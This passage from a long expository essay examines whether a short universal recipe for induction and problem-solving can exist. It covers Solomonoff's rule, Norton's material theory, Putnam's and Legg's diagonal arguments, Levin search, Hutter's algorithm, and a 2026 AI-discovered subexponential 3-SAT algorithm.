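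We could restore agreement by accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences. But as Neth notes, this would add an assumption about the world, and the theory was meant to assume only computability. The dilemma shows only that agreement isn't guaranteed. The predictions of two approximations will still converge if both are weighted averages that give some weight to the process behind the data.

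### Norton's case against universal rules

The philosopher John Norton thinks the search for a universal rule of induction is a mistake. According to his material theory of induction, facts about the subject matter justify an inductive inference, and no general form of argument can replace them. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so we can reasonably infer that all bismuth does. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, but it would be foolish to infer that all wax does. The two arguments have the same form, but bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share a melting point, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

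Elliott Sober, another philosopher whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, found a logical slip in the opposing view. Hume held that all induction depends on one principle, that nature is uniform. But even if every inductive inference needs some assumption, there need not be one assumption that they all share. (Everyone has a mother, but no one is the mother of everyone.)

Norton's main difficulty is explaining where the facts come from. Chemists learnt by induction that elements have fixed melting points. That induction needed earlier facts, which needed still earlier ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that Norton can escape this regress. They grant that the local view resembles actual research, where people argue about particular assumptions and hardly ever about the uniformity of nature. But they mention that Marc Lange has described exceptions, in which scientists made inductions with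 very little background theory.

The best reply to Norton is to accept what he says about bismuth and wax but treat the background facts as inputs to a general rule. In Bayesian reasoning, they go into the prior, and the rule for updating stays the same. Norton rejects this too, because he opposes all formal schemes for induction. But suppose a program could reproduce his chemist's reasoning, including the facts about elements and mixtures. That program is then one of the rivals on Solomonoff's list, and the regret bound limits its advantage over Solomonoff's rule to roughly the program's length. Solomonoff's rule could also learn from enough samples of iron, lead and beeswax that elements are uniform and mixtures aren't.

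This reply is weaker if there are many facts, because the chemist's lead could then outlast any human inquiry. And the choice of machine still favours some facts over others. Norton's theory describes working scientists well, but it doesn't show that no rule can be universal in the sense the regret bound defines.

### Succeeding wherever success is possible

Learning theorists have studied whether one learner can succeed wherever any learner could. The answer depends on what counts as success.

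Suppose the examples are independent draws from one unknown source, and success means that the error rate approaches the lowest possible rate as examples accumulate. In 1977 the statistician Charles Stone proved that a very short rule succeeds on every such source when the examples are lists of measurements. The rule finds the k most similar past examples and adopts the majority's label, with k growing more slowly than the number of examples. Success on every source is called universal consistency. But no rule guarantees a speed of learning on every source. Luc Devroye proved in 1982 that for any rate at which the error might fall to zero, however slow, every rule learns more slowly than that on some source.

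A textbook theorem that Sterkenburg and Grünwald report helps to explain why a learning rule has to assume something about the world. If there are a million equally common kinds of item and a learner has seen 500,000 labelled examples, at least half of the kinds are still unseen. If coin tosses decided the labels, the learner will be wrong about half of the unseen kinds on average, so its expected error rate is at least a quarter. Another rule that happened to have the right labels built in would make no errors. With more kinds of item, the learner needs more examples to do well, and there is no limit to how many kinds there might be.

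The prospects are worse if the learner has to identify the exact program behind the data. In this setting the learner sees the values f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on of an unknown function, and proposes a program after each one. It succeeds if it eventually settles on a program that computes f. In 1975 Lenore and Manuel Blum described two classes of functions that are each easy to learn:

- Some functions are zero everywhere except at finitely many points. The learner can always guess that every value it hasn't seen is zero.
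- Some functions are self-describing, which means that f(0) is the number of a program that computes f. The learner can read the answer from the first value.

No computable learner can learn both classes. Suppose a learner can learn every function in the first class. We can write a program that computes its own number, outputs it as f(0), and then simulates the learner. The program searches for a continuation that makes the learner change its guess, outputs that continuation, and searches again. It always finds one, because infinitely many functions in the first class share any given beginning, and the learner must be able to tell them apart. The resulting function is self-describing, but the learner never settles on a program for it.

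E. Mark Gold published a result in 1967 that does not rely on self-description, which may look like a trick. Stephan and Zeugmann, in *On the Uniform Learnability of Approximations to Non-Recursive Functions*, call another class of functions from the Blums' work quite natural and note that it contains no self-referential coding. Gold's learner sees the members of an unknown set of whole numbers, one at a time, and has to identify the set. If the set is finite, the learner can guess exactly the numbers seen so far. If it is the set of all whole numbers, the learner can always guess that. But no learner can identify every finite set and also the set of all whole numbers. If a learner can identify every finite set, we can show it 0 repeatedly until it guesses the set containing only 0, then show it 1 repeatedly until it guesses the set of 0 and 1, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears,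 but the learner keeps changing its guess and so never identifies the set of all whole numbers.

*Team and Probabilistic Learning* uses both results to motivate the study of teams, which succeed if at least one member does. A team of two can learn the union of the Blums' two classes, which no single computable learner can do. This gives some mathematical support to Minsky's picture of a mind with many methods, but we can know that a team succeeds without knowing which member to believe. *Some classical results in inductive inference of recursive functions* contains computer-checked proofs that, under each of several definitions of learning, the union of two learnable classes can be unlearnable.

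If unlimited hardware included an oracle that identified the programs that always finish, it would remove the Blums' obstacle. A learner could go through those programs in order and propose the first one that fits the data, and it would then learn every computable function. Gold's obstacle would remain, because no finite amount of his data can show that the set is infinite.

Steve Hanneke studied learners whose data need not be independent draws. In one version, the learner sees an item, guesses its label and then sees the true label, which depends on the item in some fixed but unknown way. The learner succeeds if its proportion of mistakes falls to zero, whatever that dependence is. Some streams of items make this impossible, such as one that never repeats an item and whose labels might follow any pattern. Hanneke calls a learner optimistically universal if it succeeds on every stream where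 success is possible.

In 2022 Moïse Blanchard found an optimistically universal learner for this version. It copies the label of the most similar earlier item but uses each earlier item at most twice. The better-known method of taking a vote among the k most similar items is not optimistically universal. Blanchard also showed that such learning is possible only if, however we sort the items into a list of categories, the proportion of items that are the first in their category falls to zero.

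In other settings, no optimistically universal learner exists. Hanneke proved this for learners that must settle all their answers when training ends. In 2023 Blanchard, Hanneke and Patrick Jaillet proved it for some learners that choose actions. A shop that sets prices, for example, sees only what the chosen price earned, and earlier prices may change how its customers behave. When payoffs can shift this way, no single learner succeeds in every situation where some learner could.

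## Does unlimited hardware mean very large or infinite?

Unlimited hardware could mean a computer that gets as much time and memory as it needs, or one that can complete an infinite amount of work. A program on the first kind may run for a trillion years, but it has to finish before anyone can use its answer. The second kind could run a program forever and then report whether it had ever stopped. Solomonoff's rule needs the second kind, because its predictions depend on what every program would eventually print. A short proof shows that every predictor on the first kind does far worse than some rival on some sequence.

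### Doing the opposite of the prediction

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published this proof in 1963 as a challenge to Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam reasoned that a machine following such a formula would be a "cleverest possible" learner. As Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam set two conditions for this learner and showed that no machine can meet both. First, whenever a program could have produced the data, the machine must eventually give each next item a probability above one half. Second, in the usual modern version, a program must be able to calculate the machine's predictions.

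A toy predictor shows why. After n bits, of which k were 1s, it gives a 1 the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), so it starts at one half and moves towards the observed frequency. Now write an opposing program that runs the predictor before each bit and prints whichever bit got the lower probability, or a 0 if there is a tie:

| Step | Bits so far | Predictor's probability for a 1 | Bit that the opposing program prints | Predictor's total loss, in bits |
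|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 4.9 |

The sequence continues 0101 forever. The predictor never gives the right bit more than an even chance, so it loses at least 1 bit at every step, while a rival that predicts the alternation loses nothing. Neth points out that the same construction produces an even simpler sequence, all zeros, against a predictor that always gives even odds.

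Repairing the predictor doesn't help. Suppose we average it, with equal weight, with a rule that assigns probability 1 to 010101. The average gives an opening 0 a probability of 3/4, so the opposing program now opens with a 1. This eliminates the rule we added, and the opposing program then prints 10010101 and so on, again defeating the predictor at every step.

The construction works against any predictor whose program always finishes. The opposing program consists of the predictor and a few extra lines, so it always finishes too, and the sequence it prints is computable. So no computable predictor learns every computable sequence, however much time, memory and data it has. This type of proof is a diagonal argument.

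Solomonoff's rule avoids this defeat only because no program can run it. Someone with an infinite machine could run it and print the opposite of each prediction, and the rule would then lose at least 1 bit at every step. But the regret bound would still hold, so in the long run every computable predictor would also lose about 1 bit per step. No program could predict such a sequence noticeably better than coin tosses.

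One of Putnam's examples was a law that puts red at the prime-numbered positions. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider it, and he wanted to allow only laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of the items just before it. This restriction excludes a great many patterns that people can recognise. A limit on running time also answers Putnam, and it excludes fewer of these patterns.

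Putnam thought scientists escape his argument. They test hypotheses as people propose them and use the earliest one that still fits the data, so they will eventually adopt any true computable hypothesis that someone proposes. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and two colleagues, replies that this method needs a supply of hypotheses from outside. If a program generates them, the program and the method together form a computable predictor, and the diagonal argument applies to it. If no program could generate them, the scientists are consulting an oracle, and Carnap's machine could consult the same one.

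### Counting more things as methods

Solomonoff's rule predicts nearly as well as every computable predictor, but it isn't computable itself. We could try to remove this mismatch by expanding the set of predictors we compare it with until the set includes the rule.

A similar argument shows that no program can list all the computable functions on the whole numbers. Suppose one could, and call the functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Define g(n) as fₙ(n) + 1. Then g is computable, but it isn't on the list, because it differs from the nth function at n. If we also allow programs that run forever on some inputs, a program can list them all. The argument then fails, because when the nth program never finishes on input n, there is no value to add 1 to.

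Levin did much the same for prediction by allowing hypotheses whose probabilities a program can only estimate from below. The mixture of all the hypotheses in his class also belongs to the class. If the class contained exactly the possible methods of prediction, this mixture would be a best method, and Putnam would be wrong.

Sterkenburg argues that this escape fails because a prediction is a ratio of two sequences' probabilities, not the probability of one sequence. Suppose a program's successive estimates of the numerator are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and its estimates of the denominator are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Neither set of estimates falls, but the ratio goes from 0.5 to 0.25 and back to 0.5. The estimates of a prediction converge on the right value, so the prediction is limit-computable. But nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is, or even whether it is better than the one before.

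A forecaster who uses these estimates must eventually stop and make a bet. If a program decides when to stop, the forecaster is using an ordinary computable predictor, and the diagonal argument defeats it. If no program could make that decision, the estimates don't give anyone a way to follow the ideal rule.

If we accept every limit-computable predictor as a method anyway, Solomonoff's rule is a method, but it no longer dominates all the others. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, defined seven classes of probability assignments, ranging from fully computable to limit-computable. For all 49 pairings, he asked whether some member of one class dominates every member of the other. No limit-computable assignment dominates all the limit-computable ones. Of the seven classes, Levin's is the largest that any limit-computable assignment dominates.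 That is a good reason to study Levin's class, but it doesn't show that the class contains every method.

Sterkenburg is right that this leaves no best method among methods of the same kind. But his argument doesn't affect the regret bound, which compares an incomputable rule with computable ones. People who call Solomonoff's rule unbeatable usually have that comparison in mind, and in it the rule has far better hardware than the methods it is compared with.

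### Why a stronger oracle doesn't settle it

We could give the rivals infinite hardware too, for example an ordinary computer connected to an oracle that determines whether any given program ever halts. With this oracle, a program can calculate Solomonoff's predictions to any accuracy and print the opposite of each one. A rival with the same oracle and a copy of that program loses nothing on the resulting sequence, while Solomonoff's rule loses at least 1 bit per step.

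Having an oracle doesn't always give such a large advantage. Number all programs, and let each bit of a sequence be 1 if the program with that number halts and 0 if it doesn't. A predictor with the oracle gets every bit right. No program can print the whole sequence, yet Solomonoff's rule does almost as well on the first million bits. Anyone who knows how many of the first million programs halt can run them all side by side until that many have stopped, and conclude that the others never will. That number takes only about 20 bits to write down. A short program containing it can therefore print the first million bits, so the rule's total loss on them is at most the length of that program, perhaps a few hundred bits, compared with a million bits for guessing.

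A mixture of all the predictors that use the halting oracle would dominate each of them. But calculating this mixture requires a stronger oracle, one that determines whether programs that use the halting oracle ever halt. Rivals with the stronger oracle can defeat the mixture by the same diagonal argument, and a mixture of those rivals requires an even stronger oracle.

This continues without end. For each oracle, a rule with a definition only a few lines long does nearly as well as every predictor that uses that oracle, but the rule needs the next, more powerful oracle. So if unlimited hardware means infinite hardware, no recipe is the best of all. At best, a short recipe does nearly as well as every rival with weaker hardware.

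### How long does a powerful predictor have to be?

A short predictor might still learn every sufficiently simple sequence, even if its computations have to finish. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved a limit on what such predictors can learn. His predictors have unlimited time, memory and data, name the next bit outright, and learn a sequence if they make only finitely many mistakes. Letting them use randomness wouldn't help, because an opposing program could estimate the probability of each guess and output the less likely bit.

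Legg proved that if a predictor learns every sequence with a description length of up to n bits, its own description length must be at least about n bits. To see why, suppose a predictor has a description length of m bits, and turning it into its opposing program takes 100 more. The opposing program's sequence then has a description length of at most m + 100 bits, and the predictor gets every bit of it wrong. If the predictor learns every sequence with a description length of up to 1,000 bits, this sequence's description length must be more than 1,000 bits, so m must be more than 900.

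The theorem allows a simple predictor to learn some very complicated sequences. A short program that looks for repeating blocks will learn any sequence that repeats, even if the block is a million coin tosses. But a short program can't learn all the sequences up to a length well beyond its own.

Legg also showed how to build a predictor that is hardly longer than the theorem requires. Of all the programs up to n bits long, some print forever and the rest eventually stop printing. The predictor stores the number that print forever, h. After seeing k bits, it runs all the programs side by side until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. From these, it picks the first program in alphabetical order whose output matches the data and copies its next bit. Once k is large enough, only the programs that print forever can print k + 1 bits, and the predictor settles on one that is always right. There are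 fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs, so h takes about n bits to write down, plus a few more to mark where the number ends.

Nearly all of the required length can therefore be a single number, h, rather than a collection of methods for different subjects like the one Minsky thought people have. For n = 1,000, h fits in about 125 bytes, or two lines of text. But no program can calculate h for every n, because it could then be used to determine which programs run forever, which no program can do in general.

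Legg concluded that elegant and highly general computable theories of prediction don't exist. He was right if "highly general" includes sequences that take any amount of time to compute. But 1,000 bits is small for ordinary software. A hundred lines of 40 characters is 32,000 bits, and the theorem allows a program of that size to learn every sequence with a description of nearly 32,000 bits. So the theorem rules out a single short program for all computable sequences, but it doesn't show that a powerful predictor has to be enormous.

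### Can mathematicians find one?

Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Legg applied Chaitin's later version of Gödel's argument to statements of the form "this predictor learns every sequence of description length up to n".

Suppose a trustworthy set of axioms proves such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A short program could then check all possible proofs in order until it found this one or another like it, and print the predictor that the proof is about. The program would need the axioms, some code for checking proofs, and the number 1,000,000, which takes only 20 bits. The predictor could therefore be described in perhaps a few thousand bits, but Legg's theorem requires nearly a million. So there is no such proof, even though the statement is true of some predictors. Legg estimated that with reasonable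 choices of axioms and machine, the barrier appears when n is around 1,000.

In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) extended both results to agents that learn from rewards, because such an agent has to predict which actions will bring rewards. He concluded that mathematics can't be used to find extremely powerful learning algorithms, and that beyond some point their development has to rely mainly on experiment.

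This conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. Except for the value of h, Legg's construction gives a complete mathematical description of a very powerful predictor, and he proved that it works if that value is correct. For large n, the axioms can't establish which value is correct. The barrier also applies only to guarantees that cover every sequence up to a certain description length, including those that take longer to compute than anyone could ever wait. Legg gave a proof for the case that leaves out these slow sequences.

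### What a very large computer can do

Legg proved that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. After n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It then copies the next bit from the first program that matches the data. The time limit can be much larger, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, as long as the predictor can calculate it. The programs can be any length, because the predictor eventually runs every program as n grows.

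The diagonal argument can't produce a sequence from the same class that this predictor fails on. A program generating such a sequence would have to run the predictor before printing each bit, which takes longer than the limit allows.

We can also get a regret bound for a computer of limited size. Choose a maximum length of l bits and a maximum running time of t steps per prediction, then proceed like this:

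1. Before each bit, run every program of up to l bits on the data so far, for t steps each.
2. If a program hasn't given a probability for the next bit by then, count its answer as one half.
3. Predict with the weighted average of the answers. Start with equal weights, and update them after each bit as in Solomonoff's rule.

There are fewer than 2ˡ⁺¹ programs, so each starts with a weight of more than 2⁻⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾. The three-line proof then shows that the average's regret against any rival within the limits is less than l + 1 bits on every sequence. If one of these rivals gives the actual sequence probability 1, the average will favour the wrong bit at most l times, because each such mistake adds at least 1 bit to the regret.

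The code for this would fill about a page, and raising l or t makes it hardly any longer. Its running time is a different matter. This table assumes a limit of a million steps for each rival and a machine that carries out 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of a leading supercomputer:

| Longest rival, in bits | Limit on regret, in bits | Time for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 2 millionths of a second |
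| 60 | 61 | 27 days |
| 100 | 101 | 80 billion years |
| 8,000 | 8,001 | about 10²³⁸⁹ years |

The averaging program takes roughly 2ˡ times as long as the rivals it has to match, where l is their length in bits, so each additional bit doubles the time. A program of only 1,000 characters is 8,000 bits long, so nobody could run the averaging program against rivals of any interesting length. However, the program is short, needs no oracle, and does eventually finish.

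This is consistent with a remark in Legg's paper, though the two may seem to conflict. Legg wrote that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that take running time into account, as long as changing a 0 to a 1 adds little complexity. Levin's measure, for example, adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so doubling the running time adds as much complexity as one extra bit of length. A rival within the limits has a complexity of at most l + log₂ t. The averaging program takes about 2ˡ⁺¹ × t steps per prediction, so its complexity is about l + log₂ t plus a constant for the page of code. It is therefore about as complex as its most complex rivals, which agrees with Legg's remark, but nearly all of that complexity comes from running time.

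Legg considered limiting the time needed to compute the sequences, but rejected the idea because the problem becomes trivial unless the predictor has a matching limit. This was sensible, since he wanted a theory that would lead to practical programs. But the trivial case is the important one for the short-recipe view, under which the recipe can have as much hardware as it needs. The recipe Legg found too easy is short, general and hard to beat within its limits. In his thesis, he wrote that the way forward seemed to be measures of complexity that count time and memory, but that their theory is notoriously difficult and leaves many basic questions open.

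The diagonal argument shows that a short predictor must take longer than the rivals it matches, since otherwise its opposing program would be one of them. It doesn't show that the predictor must take 2ˡ times as long. The lock whose combination came from scrambling a secret number suggests that such a slowdown is sometimes unavoidable, because predicting the digits may require finding the number. Other problems may be much easier. Levin search, for example, saves time by giving short programs a larger share of the running time.

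Sterkenburg is sceptical of computable stand-ins for Solomonoff's rule. He notes that we can present any computable method as an approximation to the rule by choosing a suitable universal machine and suitable limits, so calling something an approximation tells us very little. And advice to approximate the rule is little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible. The averaging program doesn't need Solomonoff's rule to justify it, because its own regret bound holds for every sequence and specifies exactly which rivals it covers. But Sterkenburg is right that it contains little method. It does well because it tries everything within its limits, and its guarantee covers only the programs on its list. Hutter's AIXItl puts similar limits on programs that choose actions.

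The guarantee also doesn't cover rivals that have as much time as the averaging program. One of them can run a copy of the program and do the opposite, and another can predict the result perfectly. This may not matter in forecasting the weather, which doesn't depend on the forecaster's program, but it would matter in rock, paper, scissors against someone who has a copy of the program and an equally fast computer. If unlimited hardware means very large hardware, then a short program can do nearly as well as every rival within stated limits of length and time, but only on a much larger computer than those rivals need.

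### Deutsch's argument from universality

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no kind of reasoning is higher than human reasoning. A person with enough paper can work through any program, just as a universal machine can. Deutsch infers that aliens or future machines could surpass people only in speed and memory, and that people can extend both by building computers. He also holds that people can come to understand anything that has an explanation.

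He is right about computation. Given enough time and paper, a person could carry out every step of the averaging program by hand. But a reasoner that can run any method may still not know which one to run. The same universal laptop can run both the toy predictor that fails forever on 0101 and an averaging program that soon predicts it well.

Deutsch could reply that people aren't stuck with one method, because they can invent new ones and criticise the old. He thinks that knowledge grows through conjecture and criticism, and rejects the idea that science works by extrapolating from data. This puts people in the position of Putnam's scientists, who will adopt any true hypothesis that someone proposes but have no guarantee that anyone will propose it. If human invention is a computable process, then there is a computable sequence that people working only from its past bits would never learn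 to predict. A program slightly longer than the one for human invention would predict it perfectly, but people could run it only if someone gave it to them.

Differences in speed can also be very large. If a good method takes 100 bits to describe and the only way to find it is to try every candidate, someone who already has it is ahead of someone who doesn't by a factor of about 10³⁰. If Deutsch's argument works, people with unlimited time could solve any problem a machine could, but they might need billions of years for a problem the machine solves in an afternoon.

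## Can one short program solve every problem almost as fast as the best program?

For any problem whose answers are easy to check, one short program is as fast as the best program, up to a constant factor. Leonid Levin announced this result in 1973. The factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but it is usually too large for the program to be useful.

Many problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to find the two prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number, but multiplying two proposed factors takes a fraction of a second. Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* gives the example of filling a grid with whole numbers from 1 to 100, given the numbers on the border and a rule for which numbers may be neighbours. With unlimited time, trying every possible answer would solve all of these problems, and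 Levin's result is about how fast they can be solved.

### Running every program at once

Levin search runs all programs and checks whatever they print, giving short programs more time than long ones. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version that works in phases:

1. Start with a budget of two steps.
2. Run each program for its share of the budget. A program of l bits gets the budget divided by 2ˡ, and programs whose share is less than one step have to wait.
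3. When a program prints an answer, check it, and count the checking as part of that program's share. If the answer is right, stop.
4. If no answer was right, double the budget and go back to step 2.

The programs are written in a code where no program is the beginning of another, so the shares never add up to more than the budget.

Suppose a 3-bit program needs 10 steps to print the right answer and have it checked. Its share of a 64-step budget is 8 steps, which is too few, but its share of a 128-step budget is 16, so the search succeeds. By then the search has used at most 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 128, or 254 steps. In general, a program of l bits that needs t steps succeeds once the budget reaches 2ˡ × t. Because the budget doubles each phase, the final budget is less than twice this amount, and all the earlier phases together use fewer steps than the last one. The search therefore takes fewer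 than 4 × 2ˡ × t steps. Running the programs side by side, without restarting them, reduces the factor to about 2ˡ.

The table applies the factor of 2ˡ to a job that the best program finishes in a millionth of a second:

| Length of the best program | Slowdown | Time that Levin search may need |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about a million | 1 second |
| 80 bits (10 characters) | about 10²⁴ | 38 billion years |
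| 1,000 bits (125 characters) | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10²⁸⁷ years |

The averaging program for prediction has a similar slowdown, but it needs limits on length and time set in advance. Levin search needs neither limit, because it can check each answer and stop when it finds a right one.

Levin stated the result in one sentence, without a proof, and his teacher Kolmogorov was not impressed by this kind of optimality. A program can be optimal in this sense and still be very slow. Li and Vitányi proposed an even simpler schedule, also described by Hutter, in which program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1213121412131215. This slows program k down by a factor of 2ᵏ. If the list runs from short programs to long ones, a 20-bit program comes after about a million others, so its slowdown factor has more than 300,000 digits. But Hutter points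 out that this schedule is also optimal up to a constant factor, because Levin's better schedule is one of the programs on the list.

### Could the slowdown be smaller?

A slowdown of l², for example, would be much milder than 2ˡ. *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* (Trevisan, 2010) shows that a slowdown this mild would settle whether P = NP, the most famous open question in computer science. P = NP is the claim that if a program can quickly check answers to a problem, then a program can also quickly solve it. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers think the claim is false.

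The proof uses programs that already contain an answer. For any puzzle that has a solution, there is a program that prints that solution when given that puzzle and tries every possibility when given any other. The program is about as long as the puzzle and its solution combined, and it solves that one puzzle very quickly. If a universal search were slower than this program by a factor of only the square of the program's length, the search would also solve the puzzle quickly. The same would be true for every solvable puzzle, so P would equal NP.

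So unless P = NP, a short program that can replace every longer one must run slower than they do, and the slowdown must grow faster than any fixed power of their length l. The lock whose combination was chosen by dice presents the same difficulty, since knowing the combination saves a great deal of searching. Trevisan's argument does not rule out a slowdown that is smaller than 2ˡ but larger than every power of l.

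### Hutter's factor of 5

Levin search is of no use when answers are hard to check. If a program reports that a puzzle has exactly 4,197 solutions, there may be no quick way to tell whether it is right. Hutter's algorithm gets round this by checking programs instead of answers. The user supplies an exact definition of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and three processes then share the computer:

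- One process gets a tenth of the time. It writes out every possible proof from a fixed set of axioms, starting with the shortest. Some proofs establish that a certain program always gives the answers the user's definition requires, and that it never exceeds a stated time limit. The process adds each such program to a list, along with its limit.
- Another tenth of the time goes to working out what each of these limits comes to for the input at hand.
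- The remaining eight tenths go to running the listed program with the lowest limit found so far. The process runs it for 1 step, then starts again and runs it for 2, then 4, then 8, and switches to a better program whenever the list offers one.

If p is any program with such a proof, and t(x) is its time limit on input x, Hutter's algorithm takes at most

    5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

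steps, where d and c depend on p but not on x. The 5 comes from the restarts. The first run that is long enough lasts at most 2t(x) steps, and all the runs up to that point add up to less than 4t(x). They get only eight tenths of the computer's time, and 4 divided by 0.8 is 5.

Hutter illustrates the result with the multiplication of two square tables of numbers, each with n rows. The usual method takes about 2n³ steps, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes a multiple of n^2.81. Nobody knows whether any method takes only a multiple of n² log n. If one does, and the axioms are enough to prove that it works, then Hutter's algorithm already multiplies very large tables at least about a fifth as fast as that method.

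The huge slowdown of Levin search is now in the constants d and c. The constant c is roughly 2 to the power of the proof's length in bits, times the square of that length and some smaller factors. For a 1,000-character proof, that is more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ steps. These steps are needed only once, because the proof search can keep its list for the next input. But Trevisan notes that c can't be made polynomial in the lengths of the program and its proof unless P = NP, since programs that contain an answer have short proofs of correctness.

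Hutter's algorithm can take the shortest program that provably solves a problem, however slow, as the definition of that problem. The combination is only a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest program, and on large inputs it is nearly as fast as any program with a proof. Looking for longer programs, Hutter writes, saves "at most a finite number of computation steps". This gives the short-recipe view only limited support, because 10²⁴⁰⁰ is also a finite number of steps, so the theorem doesn't rule out that every program anyone could actually run is long.

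The algorithm also needs an exactly defined problem. Hutter says the theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems. This excludes much of what people call reasoning. For example, McCarthy's barometer question has no formal definition from which a proof could start.

Hutter's algorithm could never add itself to its own list. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that a proof of its correctness would also prove that the axioms are consistent, and Gödel showed that such axioms cannot prove their own consistency.

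### Problems with no fastest program

Some problems have no best program. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that for any computable speed-up, such as replacing t steps with log t steps, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by another with that speed-up on all but finitely many inputs. The faster program can be improved in the same way, so the improvements never end. They do have to end on any single input, since every program takes at least one step. But each new program is faster on all inputs beyond some point, and that point keeps moving further out.

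This is consistent with Hutter's theorem, which compares his algorithm only with programs that the axioms can prove correct. His algorithm solves Blum's problem too, so some other program must be far faster than it on nearly all inputs. If the axioms could prove that program correct, Hutter's algorithm would be slower by at most a constant factor, even if nobody could give a good time limit for that program. So the faster program gives the right answers, but the axioms can't prove that it does. Stronger axioms would prove more programs correct, but Blum's theorem would then provide still faster ones that those axioms can't prove correct.

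The programs in Blum's sequence have to get longer as they get faster, and no program can generate the sequence. This gives some support to people who doubt the short recipe, but not much, because Blum used a diagonal argument to construct problems with this property. Problems with quickly checkable answers don't behave like this. Levin search tests each answer instead of relying on a proof, so its guarantee covers every program, including those that nobody could prove correct.

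### The case of 3-SAT

A recent discovery lets us see how much these guarantees help on a real problem, 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses about variables that can each be true or false. Each clause gives up to three conditions, at least one of which must hold, such as "Ann sits at table 1, or Bob doesn't, or Cara does". The task is to find values that satisfy every clause, or to report that there are none. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

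Researchers had found much faster methods than trying everything. In *3-SAT Faster and Simpler* (2011), Hertli proved a bound of about 1.308ⁿ for n variables, which is roughly 5 × 10¹¹ for 100 variables. But all these methods took exponential time, so each additional variable multiplied the time by a fixed number above 1. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this would always be so, and that no method could bring that number arbitrarily close to 1. Their proposal, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, became the basis for hundreds of other results.

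It is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm, found by an AI system, that takes subexponential time. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both as

    2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent is n multiplied by a quantity that falls very slowly towards zero as n grows. If we ignore the constant hidden by the big-O notation and use logarithms to base 2, this quantity is about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.13 for 2^10,000 variables.

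The algorithms count a formula's solutions, but a program can use the counts to find one. It sets the first variable to "true" and counts the solutions that remain. If none remain, it switches the variable to "false". Then it does the same with the next variable. This program was on Levin's list from the beginning. So, though nobody knew it, the program that Levin described in 1973 already took subexponential time on every formula that has a solution, 26 years before anyone stated the hypothesis. If P = NP, it even solves all these formulas in polynomial time.

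Levin search runs forever on a formula without a solution, because no answer ever passes the check. Hutter's 2002 algorithm does stop. There is now a machine-checked proof that Anthropic's algorithm works, and given strong enough axioms, Hutter's search through all proofs would eventually find an equivalent one. Hutter's algorithm was therefore subexponential on every formula, with or without a solution.

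None of this would have helped anyone solve a formula. Suppose the new program is 10,000 bits long. Levin search might have to work through something like 2^10,000 programs before it ran the first step of this one. On a formula with 200 variables it would finish long before that, but only because the list also contains programs that just print a particular string of 200 bits. It would in effect be guessing the answer, more slowly than by trying all the combinations.

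The new algorithms are impractical too. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates the size at which Anthropic's algorithm begins to beat the best older ones on general formulas. As published, it needs about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables. Majdoddin's improvements lower this to about 2^(8.6 billion), a number with more than two billion digits. For formulas that large, the slowdown of Levin search hardly matters, since a factor of 2^10,000 adds only 10,000 to the exponent of the running time, which itself has billions of digits. Levin search, published in 1973, would therefore start to beat the older methods at almost the same size as Anthropic's algorithm.

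Hutter ended his paper by asking whether searching for programs that are fastest on very large inputs usually produces programs that are slow on inputs of practical size. His examples suggested that it does, though he said this might only reflect our inability to do better. The first subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT are another example. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, told AFP that its refutation was "still a theoretical result" but opened up the possibility of much more efficient computing.

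The AI systems found a good program without going through 2^10,000 candidates, but Levin's theorem doesn't show how to do that. His search treats a promising idea the same as a meaningless string of equal length. Even a successful search would explain nothing, because it outputs a solution to one formula and not the method that produced it. In the same interview, published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said that the thought process people share when they solve a problem is often more valuable than the solution. He regretted that no human had found this one.

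### Programs that improve their own search

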